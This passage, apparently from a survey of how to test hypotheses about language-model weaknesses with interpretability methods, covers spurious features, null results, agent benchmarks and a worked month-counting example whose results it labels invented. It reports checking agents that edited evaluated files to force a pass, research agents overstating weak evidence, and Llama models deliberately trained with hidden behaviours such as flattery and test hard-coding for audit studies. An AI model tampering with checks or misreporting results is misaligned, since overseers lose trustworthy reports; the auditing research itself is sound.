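But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. The two are unrelated in normal use, but a map can pick out a direction halfway between them. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", so the subject's gender seems to control the verb's number. Unlike the illusion that Makelov,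 Lange and Nanda described, this one uses a direction that is active on ordinary inputs. The researchers found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

The model's ordinary answers show that the claim about gender is false, because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are". A spurious alignment would be harder to notice with a weakness hypothesis, because the faulty algorithm it proposes was designed to match the model's ordinary mistakes.

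### Do prediction and repair suffice?

The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one if it lets people predict and change what the model does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding similarly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Wu and colleagues used this argument as part of their defence of distributed alignment search against the charge that its findings were illusory.

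A developer who only wants correct answers can reasonably write dates in words if that corrects the errors, without knowing whether token splitting damaged the dates or later layers failed to use their order. But if a new version of the model keeps each year in one token, the errors should disappear under the first explanation and remain under the second. A successful repair is therefore evidence that the repair works on the inputs tested, but the choice of explanation matters again once the inputs or the model change.

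Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave a single explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a competing explanation. A stricter form of causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. They also suggest combining several criteria, which seems most practical because an explanation that passes one test by a trick may fail another.

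The likelihood ratio shows how far a tester needs to narrow down the possible explanations. If every result the tester could get is equally likely under two explanations, no result can favour one over the other, and the tester should report both. If the explanations predict different results for a test the tester can run, the tester should run that test next.

### What failure to find a feature shows

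A search for a feature that represents the order of events may find nothing for at least three reasons. The model may not represent the order at that layer. The dictionary may spread the information across several features instead of having a single feature for it. Or the information may be in the reconstruction error.

In the toy example from the background section, the activation (1.7, 1.9, 1.0) had a reconstruction error of (0.1, −0.1, 0). A common measure of fidelity is 1 minus the error's length divided by the activation's length, which is about 0.95 here. Despite this high fidelity, the sign of the error's first entry could record which event came first, and no feature would show it.

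Training the same kind of probe on the activation, the reconstruction and the error helps to tell the cases apart:

| Where the probe can read the order | Likely reason for finding no feature |
|---|---|
| Activation and reconstruction | Several features share the information |
| Activation and error, but not reconstruction | The SAE leaves the information out |
| None of the three | The information is absent at this layer, or the probe can't read it |

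In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) report a case where a search for features would have missed a signal with a strong effect. They copied activations from runs where Gemma 3 4B translated well to runs where it translated badly. When the successful translation was into English, copying the activation at the end of the prompt switched 76–97% of the outputs to English. Adding a single averaged direction also worked. Changing SAE features related to the languages left the share of English outputs at its usual 0–5%, although the SAE's fidelity was at least 0.90.

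For Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE's fidelity was only 0.26 to 0.55, and Qian and Scherrer marked the same test "n/a" instead of reporting a negative result. That was the right decision, because an SAE that loses so much of the activation could easily have lost the signal too. They also warn that a failed intervention at one token doesn't show that a signal is absent from the model, since other tokens or several layers together may carry it.

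How much a null result means depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model doesn't represent the order of events, and that if it doesn't, the search would still turn up a false match 10% of the time. If the search would find a real representation 60% of the time, finding nothing raises that 30% chance to 49%. If it would succeed only 15% of the time, finding nothing raises the chance to just 31%. The earlier control, looking for which building a question mentions first, can also be used to estimate this success rate.

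### Refuted or untested

A hypothesis is refuted when it made a definite prediction, the test could have detected the predicted effect, and the result was very unlikely under the hypothesis. For example, the earlier prediction was that eight-digit dates lower accuracy by at least ten points, and the standard error was about three points. The measured gap would fall below five points about 5% of the time if the true gap were ten points, and about 95% of the time if there were no gap. A measured gap below five points would therefore lower the hypothesis's probability from 30% to about 2%, which is low enough to call the hypothesis refuted.

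A hypothesis remains untested if the result would be about equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. This happens when a probe also fails on its control, when the SAE's fidelity is too low, or when the hypothesis is too vague to predict anything.

A refutation applies only to the claim that was tested. If removing "dates" doesn't correct the model's comparison of 9.11 with 9.8, and no other component hides the effect of the removal, that counts against "dates" as the cause, but the model still gets the comparison wrong. If eight-digit dates cause no extra errors, the model may still confuse the order of events in stories. An AI system can reasonably propose this next, but it is a new hypothesis and needs its own prediction and new questions to test it.

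## How reliably AI agents do the checking

An AI agent can carry out most of the steps described so far by itself, including writing test texts, measuring features, running interventions and reporting whether a hypothesis passed. To find out how well agents do this, researchers mostly give them tasks that someone has already answered and compare the answers.

### Finding a feature for a given concept

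SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, is the most direct test. An agent receives the name of a concept, such as Portuguese text or weather forecasts, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes its own texts, up to 64 at a time, and checks which features are most active on them or how active particular features are. It then submits one feature. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts at layer 9 or layer 20, three of them at both. Ten agents attempted every task three times, for 600 investigations in total.

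The researchers compare each submission with an "expert" feature, which they took from a public collection or selected themselves. They measure activation on eight texts that express the concept and twelve controls that don't, none of which the agents have seen. One score compares how prominent the two features are:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all features are sorted by their strength on the concept's texts, and r_exp is the expert feature's position. A score of 100 means that both are equally prominent. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates the concept's texts from the controls:

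Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the chance that a random text about the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control does, with ties counting as half. For steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in Gemma's answers to 20 instructions:

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

T_f is the average rating with steering, T_base is the rating without it, and T_random is the rating when the researchers add a random direction of the same length.

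OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, submitted a Portuguese feature with an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert feature. Its rank score was therefore 100 × 26 / 655.6 ≈ 4. The feature was more active on every Portuguese text than on any control, so it scored 100 for selectivity. Steering with it raised the rating by 3.55 points more than the better control did, which gave it a score of 89.

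These are the averages over all tasks for the expert features and five of the ten agents:

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
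| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agent scores 92.91 on selectivity, close to the expert features' 98.92. The gap may be partly artificial, because the researchers checked most of the expert features on the same texts they later used for scoring.

The gap in steering is much larger, 31.47 against 57.75, and Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in "causal validation". But the agents could only measure activations, not steer the model, before submitting a feature. The result therefore shows that features chosen for their activations often steer poorly. The experiment didn't test how well an agent would run or interpret an intervention.

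### Good controls and misread results

Agents were often good at writing controls. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, one candidate had a strength of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill. Opus 5 then tried texts that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The candidate reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting those letters. Opus 5 rejected it and submitted the expert feature, which was almost inactive on both texts.

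The same model made a basic mistake with Portuguese. It wrote a short text about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted was stronger on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. One of its controls described a married accountant's habits, allergies and family history without mentioning any symptoms. The chosen feature had a strength of 70.25 on this text, which suggests that it responds to the format of medical records. In its report, GLM-5.2 called the response negligible. When the researchers steered with the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

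In both cases the agent had written the right control and then misjudged the result. This kind of mistake is fairly easy to prevent. A tester can set a rule in advance, such as rejecting any feature that is more active on a control than on the matching target text, and apply it with a few lines of code. That rule would have stopped Opus 5's Portuguese submission.

More testing doesn't necessarily lead an agent to submit the expert feature. Opus 5 submitted it in 25 of 60 investigations, and in another 27 it tested the feature directly but chose a different one. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted it in 24 investigations, and in another 21 it saw the feature but didn't test it.

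Choosing a different feature from the expert's isn't always an error, because some of the expert features are disputable. In one of Sol's tests, the Portuguese expert feature was more active on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language (33.67) than on a paragraph written in Portuguese (20.96). The feature Sol chose did not activate on the English paragraph and steered slightly better than the expert feature. But Sol's feature scored only 64 overall on the task, compared with 95 for the expert feature, because it was less prominent in the dictionary.

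The steering score also doesn't measure damage to the answers. For property listings, a feature that Kimi K3 chose had more than twice the expert feature's effect, but 52.5% of the steered answers were broken or repetitive.

SAEScientist-Bench tests only one step in checking a weakness hypothesis. The agent doesn't have to think of the concept, and none of the tasks involves a question that Gemma gets wrong.

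### Checking the code as well as the report

GLM-5.2's report would have misled anyone who didn't look at the measurements. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent to catch such discrepancies. Their system, MechEvalAgent, receives the code and data of an interpretability study along with the written account, and works through a list of yes-or-no checks in three groups:

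- Coherence covers whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions, including their statistical significance and the size of the effects.
- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and whether a fresh run gives the same results. The agent that repeats the work can't see the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers.
- Generalizability covers whether the findings hold for another model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

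MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating published work and half by investigating open questions, and people had written the other ten. Human experts went through the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. When it could not run code, or had only the report to read, agreement fell to about 45%.

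Some of the 51 additional issues may be false alarms, because MechEvalAgent ran three times on each study and a check counted as failed if any run failed it. If each run independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a check, the chance that at least one of three would do so is about 14%. The experts rated the evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were three of the paper's own authors, only one of them assessed each study, and they rated a single run. An 80% agreement rate is also weaker evidence of reliability when most checks pass, because an evaluator that passed everything would often agree.

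Some of the examples are still convincing. One research agent tried to repeat a well-known study of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects. The circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong answer, but the agent concluded that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. In another study, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

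A third agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. Those examples gave 0.66 and the full dataset gave 0.72, so the shortcut didn't inflate the result, but a reader couldn't have known that. Bai and colleagues report that research agents often claim positive results on weak evidence. They give examples but don't measure how often agents try several analyses and report the most favourable one. An agent that does this has the multiple-testing problem described earlier, and readers of its report can't detect the problem unless someone logs the discarded runs.

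Early versions of the checking agent, MechEvalAgent, sometimes edited the files they were evaluating to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted the agent's access to the files and used version control to monitor for changes. Any agent that tests a hypothesis about a model's weakness needs the same restriction on its test questions, its answer key and the description of what result would refute the hypothesis.

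### When the agent already knows the answer

Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent with the −4.2% circuit may have remembered the published conclusion. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent designed its own experiments, including activation patching. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to those of the researchers who had published the circuits.

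The agent's answers often matched, but so did those of a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual components and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. It also made some mistakes, so a few mistakes don't prove that an agent is working from the evidence.

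To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled version of themselves:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at any noise level α. Claude's accuracy dropped substantially, but only when α was above 0.7, so memory can't account for all of its performance. At lower noise levels, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recovered the pattern from the remaining signal.

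An agent can also guess well without having memorized anything. Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, before any experiment. The explanation that a model reads 9.11 as a date has been public since 2024, so an agent that "discovers" date neurons behind the error may only be repeating it. A tester can ask the agent for its best explanation before it sees any data. If the agent gives the same explanation after the experiments, the match is only weak evidence of how it used the results, and the tester should check whether shuffled results would have changed its explanation.

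Published answers can be wrong or incomplete as well. One study described a component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent graded against the published description would have lost marks for rejecting it.

The researchers therefore propose a check that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on whether heads were closer, by this measure, to others in their group than to heads in other groups. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored about −0.2 to −0.3, and the agent's groups mostly fell in between. The check tests only whether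 the agent put the right heads together, so the agent could still be wrong about what those heads do.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can also avoid disputed answers by building the thing that the agent has to explain. *FIND* (2023) did this with artificial functions. An agent could try inputs, such as country names, and had to describe what the function did. The study concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to automate such work reliably on their own.

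In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on short programs, artificial languages and equations whose rules the researchers knew. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while a statistical method kept improving with more. GPT-4o improved when it could choose its own inputs, but when the researchers gave the results of those experiments to another run of GPT-4o, the second run did worse than the first. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date. The last finding is still relevant to how a check is organised, because a judge that only reads another agent's results may understand them less well than one that runs its own tests.

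Artificial functions are much simpler than language models, so researchers also plant faults in language models. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three succeeded. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent also found the hidden objective.

Testing an agent on one model gives little idea of how often it would succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour through example conversations in some versions and through documents describing it in others, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

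An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and ended with ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text rather than as a chat.

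SAE features gave little benefit overall. For models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence that the agent fails to use.

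SAE features did help in one case, with one of the models that were sceptical about regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it could see the features, up from 1 in 16 without them. Three other tools raised this to 14 or 15 runs.

The scoring has two weaknesses. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an agent could include flattery every time and sometimes be right without investigating. Also, every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. Someone checking weakness hypotheses needs to know this false-positive rate at least as much as the success rate.

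### What a planted fault says about a natural one

Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small part of what a model represents, while an accidental fault may be more diffuse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this by comparing a model's weights before and after the training and keeping only the main direction of the change, which isolates the planted behaviour. A tester who suspects that Llama is bad with dates usually can't do the same, because there is no earlier version of Llama that was good with them.

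Even among planted faults, the agent's success depends heavily on how the researchers planted them. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the planted behaviour in 51.3% of runs for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The recovery rate for one type of planted fault is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for another type, and presumably a worse estimate of the rate for natural faults.

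Failing a test with planted faults is stronger evidence about an agent's reliability than passing one. If an agent can't find a fault that researchers planted, its failure to find a natural one is very weak evidence that none exists. A tester can run such a trial before the real investigation, preferably including some unaltered models to reveal false alarms.

The trial should also test whether the agent can identify why a model fails, since a weakness hypothesis states a cause. AuditBench tests only whether an agent can identify what a model does. Researchers could train one model to confuse the day and the month in eight-digit dates, and another to read the order of events correctly but then ignore it. Both would get questions about dates wrong, and the agent would have to work out which model had which fault.

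### When one model proposes, labels and judges

In the simplest automated check, a single language model proposes the weakness, labels the features, writes the test texts and decides whether the result supports the proposal. InterpAgent works roughly like this when it revises a label. If the model misunderstands something at the start, the error can pass through every later stage.

For example, a model that treats durations only as numbers with units would never test a "durations" label on the earlier sentence about the siege, so it couldn't discover that the feature needs a digit to activate. Similarly, if the judge marking the answers makes the same mistakes with dates as the model under test, it will mark wrong answers as correct and hide the weakness.

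A judge approves more false explanations when it shares the misunderstandings behind them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 explanations, of which 40 are true. A judge that approves 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones will approve 36 and 12, so 75% of the approved explanations are true. Now suppose that half of the 60 false explanations rest on misunderstandings that the judge shares, and that it approves 90% of those. It will then approve 33 false explanations instead of 12, and only 52% of the approved explanations will be true.

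Requiring a second judge to approve as well raises this share to only 56% if that judge has the same misunderstandings as the first, but to 83% if it doesn't share them. Running the same judge several times, as Tan and colleagues did with two passes of GPT-4o, reduces random variation in the ratings but doesn't correct errors that the runs share.

Using a model from another company helps only if the two models differ on the point in question. Claude and GPT-5 come from different companies, but both had learned about the indirect-object circuit. To see whether two judges make the same mistakes, a tester can give them a set of explanations known to be false and count how many both approve. If each judge approves 20% and their errors are independent, about 4% should be approved by both. A figure near 20% would mean that the second judge rejects almost none of the false explanations the first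 one approves.

Code can make some decisions without a judge, such as whether a model's answer matches a calendar or whether a feature's strength exceeds a fixed threshold. In SAEScientist-Bench, the rank and selectivity scores are computed directly from activations, so a judge affects only the steering score.

Blinding the judge helps when a check has to rely on judgement. GPT-4o saw the steered answer, the normal answer and the random control unlabelled and in random order, so labels couldn't bias it towards the steered one. The protection is incomplete, since an answer in Portuguese is easy to identify when the other two are in English. When testing a weakness, the tester can also hide the hypothesis from the judge and ask only whether each answer is correct. Blinding doesn't correct the judge's existing misunderstandings, however.

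People can catch some of these errors. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed, including one where an agent had reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over a whole task when the figure came from translation alone. People also make mistakes. One expert criticised an agent for switching models without a reason, but the code switched models only if the original failed to load.

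Human checking is also slow. The experts took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually finished in less than 30 minutes on studies by AI agents and about an hour on those by people. A practical compromise is to have agents check everything and people check a random sample, examining the raw measurements before they read the agent's verdict. If people find that 5 of 50 approved explanations are wrong, the error rate among approved explanations is probably between 3% and 22%. Checking those 50 would take 110 hours at 2.2 hours each.

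The sample should include explanations that the agent rejected. GLM-5.2 dismissed a strong response as negligible, and an agent that makes this mistake can also dismiss a result that supports a competing explanation. Reviewers who read only the explanations it approved won't find that error.

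## Temporal reasoning: one hypothesis tested from start to finish

Before testing the claim that a model reasons poorly about time, a tester has to choose which skill to test, because a model can be good at one and bad at another. Benchmarks of temporal reasoning mix several skills: putting events in order, calculating dates and durations, recalling what was true in a given year, and knowing what time it is now.

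### What recent evaluations show

Recent models have little trouble ordering events they know about, provided they reason before answering. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 could sort lists of events they knew from training. At medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 made no mistakes at any list length. At low effort it did worse on longer lists, as older models had. In a harder task, the models had to pick out the events that met a condition before sorting them. Most failures occurred when selecting the events, so a low score on that task is weak evidence that a model struggles with order.

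Date arithmetic is harder, at least for small models. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was 90% accurate at telling whether two differently written dates were the same, but got only 34.5% of date calculations right, such as finding the date 10,000 days before another. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 56.7% of the calculations right. Both models are old, and a current model that writes out its working would probably do much better.

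The language of the question matters too. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) translated 750 questions into four other languages and varied the date formats. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% in English and 41.3% in Hausa. Some scores look odd, though. Qwen 3 14B scored 19.0% in English while the much smaller Qwen 3 4B scored 54.7%, which suggests that the format of the answers affected the marks.

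Counting in months shows more clearly where a model goes wrong. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What month is six months after August?", up to twelve months ahead. It got 82% right, compared with 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, and mostly erred when the answer fell in the next cycle. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked about months up to 95 months ahead. The model got every question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 36.3% right overall.

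Knowing the time is a separate problem, and it persists in recent agents. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates before starting an agentic task were five to ten times the actual duration. *AgentTime* (2026) describes TicToc, a test in which agents must consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look it up again. Agents kept failing even when they had timestamps, so they lacked something other than the time itself. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) prompts models for the year with both a question and an unfinished statement, which is sensible because a model might handle only one of the two.

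Temporal reasoning also may not be a single ability, or even two. Benchmark designers often divide it into arithmetic (calculating with dates) and semantics (understanding before and after). Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, trained six small models on either the arithmetic or the semantic part of one of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the part used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the same kind of question in the other benchmark.

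Abbood and colleagues then trained the models on difficult mathematics and logic unrelated to time. The models improved at quantitative and logical reasoning, but their average accuracy on temporal questions didn't change. Training on temporal questions mostly improved performance on questions that require everyday or social knowledge. They conclude that the benchmarks largely reward remembering how time usually works. That conclusion relies on GPT-4o's ratings of what each question requires, although ratings by a Gemini model gave broadly similar results.

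A tester who wants a clear answer should therefore choose a narrow skill that needs little knowledge. Counting forward in months is a good choice because it doesn't depend on how many days each month has, and because researchers already know something about how one open model does it.

### How Llama counts in months

The simplest of the four rival explanations is that the necessary information never reaches the activations. Early work made this unlikely for ordinary dates. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that models represent time linearly, so a simple probe can recover when something happened. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that weekdays and months lie on circles. If month m sits at an angle of 2πm/12, adding six months to August means turning halfway round the circle to February. A natural guess was that models answer questions about months by making this turn.

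Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14, as it would for any two numbers, and later converts 14 to February. They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which finds the part of an activation that holds a given variable. When they swapped either the starting month or the number of months to add just before the layer 18 MLP, the answer changed as predicted more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, the figure for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, presumably because the model had already combined the two numbers.

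The model appears to hold the sum n on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, its position is

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The periods are those of ordinary decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, not 12. The sums 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10 but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20. Just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A circle for the answer month appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

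The strongest evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt made it output a number. Two month questions with the same answer, September, produced 9 or 21 depending on their sums. A representation of the month alone couldn't produce different numbers for the same month.

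They also copied activations from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these interventions, the addition prompt produced the correct sum. This supports the explanation that the information is present but later layers don't use it properly. It doesn't cover every error, because in the other 37% the sum may have been wrong or the patch may have failed.

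The shared addition is also relevant to the explanation that dates are just hard arithmetic. A model that adds months with the same neurons it uses for numbers should make mistakes with months whenever it adds badly. But if it computes the correct sum and still answers wrongly, the mistake needs a different explanation.

Todd and colleagues tried to repair the model by sharpening its circles. They trained a small set of added weights to move the activations for the starting month and the number of months closer to their ideal positions, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. This improvement alone does not show that blurred circles had caused the errors.

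They then copied only the sharpened circles from the trained model into the original. Accuracy reached 37.3%, no better than when they copied a random part of the activation that was the same size. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, they recovered most of the gain. So training had also changed something outside the circles, and the repair depended on that change.

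### Dates in pieces

The remaining explanation is that splitting dates into tokens damages them. The 2025 study by Bhatia and colleagues measures the damage with a fragmentation ratio,

F = 0.10 s + 0.10 l + 0.05 (N − N₀) + 0.30 θ.

Here s is 1 if a token boundary cuts through the day, month or year, and l is 1 if separators such as slashes are lost. N is the number of tokens and N₀ the number in an ideal split. θ measures how different the two sets of tokens are, from 0 to 1. For example, Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06. The ideal split is 10, 27 and 1606, which has the same number of tokens but shares none with Llama's. So s and θ are both 1, the other terms are 0, and F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

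F correlated with accuracy at −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and at −0.42 across six date formats. These correlations are moderate, and the models also differ in size and training. The effect of separators is easier to interpret because it appears within one model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 71.2% when dates had slashes (DD/MM/YYYY) and 61.2% when the same digits ran together.

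The researchers also trained probes on four Qwen2.5 models to tell whether two differently written dates were the same. For historical dates, the probe first reached 80% accuracy at layer 4 in the largest model and layer 12 in the smallest. They concluded that larger models put the pieces together earlier. Their results for dates between 2010 and 2025 don't fit this, since the largest model needed 17 layers and a model about a fifth of its size needed 16. (The smallest never reached 80%.)

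In the 2026 multilingual study, Bhatia and colleagues found that fragmentation correlated strongly with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) but only weakly in English (−0.17). In English, accuracy correlated more with how well a linear probe could read dates from the activations (0.77). This correlation is across models, and a better-trained model may both represent dates more clearly and do better arithmetic without one causing the other. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. All their English dates had separators or month names, so fragmentation could still lower accuracy on dates like 14032018.

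### Heads and features for other temporal skills

Several studies have found components that deal with time but not with date arithmetic. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that help a model recall facts that change, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004. They compared circuits for such facts with circuits for facts that stay the same, and found a few "temporal heads" that appeared only in the former. They then switched these heads off:

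| Model | Changing facts, before and after | Unchanging facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The percentages are average probabilities of the correct answer. The effect is selective, but the models kept most of their ability to recall changing facts, so other components must contribute or compensate. The heads also responded to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which gives no numerical year. They might help explain why a model names the wrong president, but not why it miscounts months. *PRISM Edit* (2026) separates two possible sources of errors in recalling such facts by corrupting the time tokens and the subject tokens separately.

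Causal evidence also suggests that models use their information about order in one task, judging the order of events in a long text. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that removing or amplifying one direction in two Llama 3 models substantially changed their accuracy on this task. The text was from a published book that may have been in their training data, so some of the accuracy could come from memory.

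Another temporal failure is look-ahead bias, where a model asked to forecast from an earlier date uses its knowledge of what happened later. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, searched for features behind it in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They used questions from the prediction market Kalshi, each with the date on which the market opened. They counted an answer as time-aware if the model chose the favourite at that date, and as biased if it chose the eventual outcome when that hadn't been the favourite. They then looked for features more often active in one group than in the other.

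One candidate feature for look-ahead bias in Gemma was labelled "dates like 2023". The researchers discarded it because their questions came from 2022 and 2023, so it probably reflected the dataset. They tested the remaining five candidates, two for time awareness and three for look-ahead bias, on other tasks, such as predicting which firm a company would try to buy. Amplifying the time-awareness feature labelled "by and before" reduced the model's use of later knowledge. Amplifying the other, "years and dates", had no useful effect, and neither did suppressing the three candidates for look-ahead bias.

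The researchers limited steering strength so that scores on two general benchmarks stayed above 90% of normal. Even so, steering with one Qwen feature seemed to reduce the bias only because it confused the model about which period it was in.

### Setting up the test

A complete test for one open model could look like this. The set-up draws on the published work, but all the results are invented.

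An AI system reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reasons poorly about time. The tester narrows this to the hypothesis that when a count of months runs past December, the model usually computes the right sum but gives the wrong month. The tester writes the months as words, which English tokenizers usually keep as single tokens, so token splitting is unlikely to matter.

There are 432 questions, one for each starting month and each sum from 13 to 48. Each has two partners that use the same numbers:

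| Version | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Months | What month is eight months after September? | May |
| Plain sum | What is 9 + 8 − 12? | 5 |
| Chairs | Twelve chairs numbered 1 to 12 stand in a circle. Which chair is eight places after chair 9? | 5 |

The plain sum tests whether the model can do the arithmetic, but it is slightly easier because it states what to subtract. The chair questions require the same steps as the month questions. In a pilot, people got 94% of the month questions and 93% of the chair questions right, so the two are about equally difficult for people. The month questions also require converting between names and numbers, which the model does correctly for all twelve months in both directions. The tester avoids the notation "17 mod 12" because Feucht and colleagues found that Llama was surprisingly bad at it.

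The tester sets aside half of the questions, 216, for the final test and uses the other 216 for exploration. Each question stays in the same half as its partners, so that no pair of numbers appears in both halves.

### A tempting feature and a less obvious one

On the exploration half, the model gets 108 of the 216 month questions right. The tester uses an SAE on the last token at layer 19, just after the addition that Feucht and colleagues found. Their study used the base model, so the tester first repeats some of their patches on the Instruct version. About 400 features are active on some of the questions but not all. The tester keeps the 20 features for which accuracy drops most when the feature is active.

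One of the 20 features is labeled "lengths of time". The model gets 33% of the questions right when this feature is active and 56% when it is inactive. The 23-point gap is about three standard errors, and the worst of 400 unrelated features would typically look about as bad by chance. Someone who expects a weakness with time could therefore mistake this feature for evidence of one.

Another feature is labelled "end of the year". Accuracy is 30% when it is active and 62% when it is inactive. The label suggests that the feature may lower accuracy by pulling the answer towards December.

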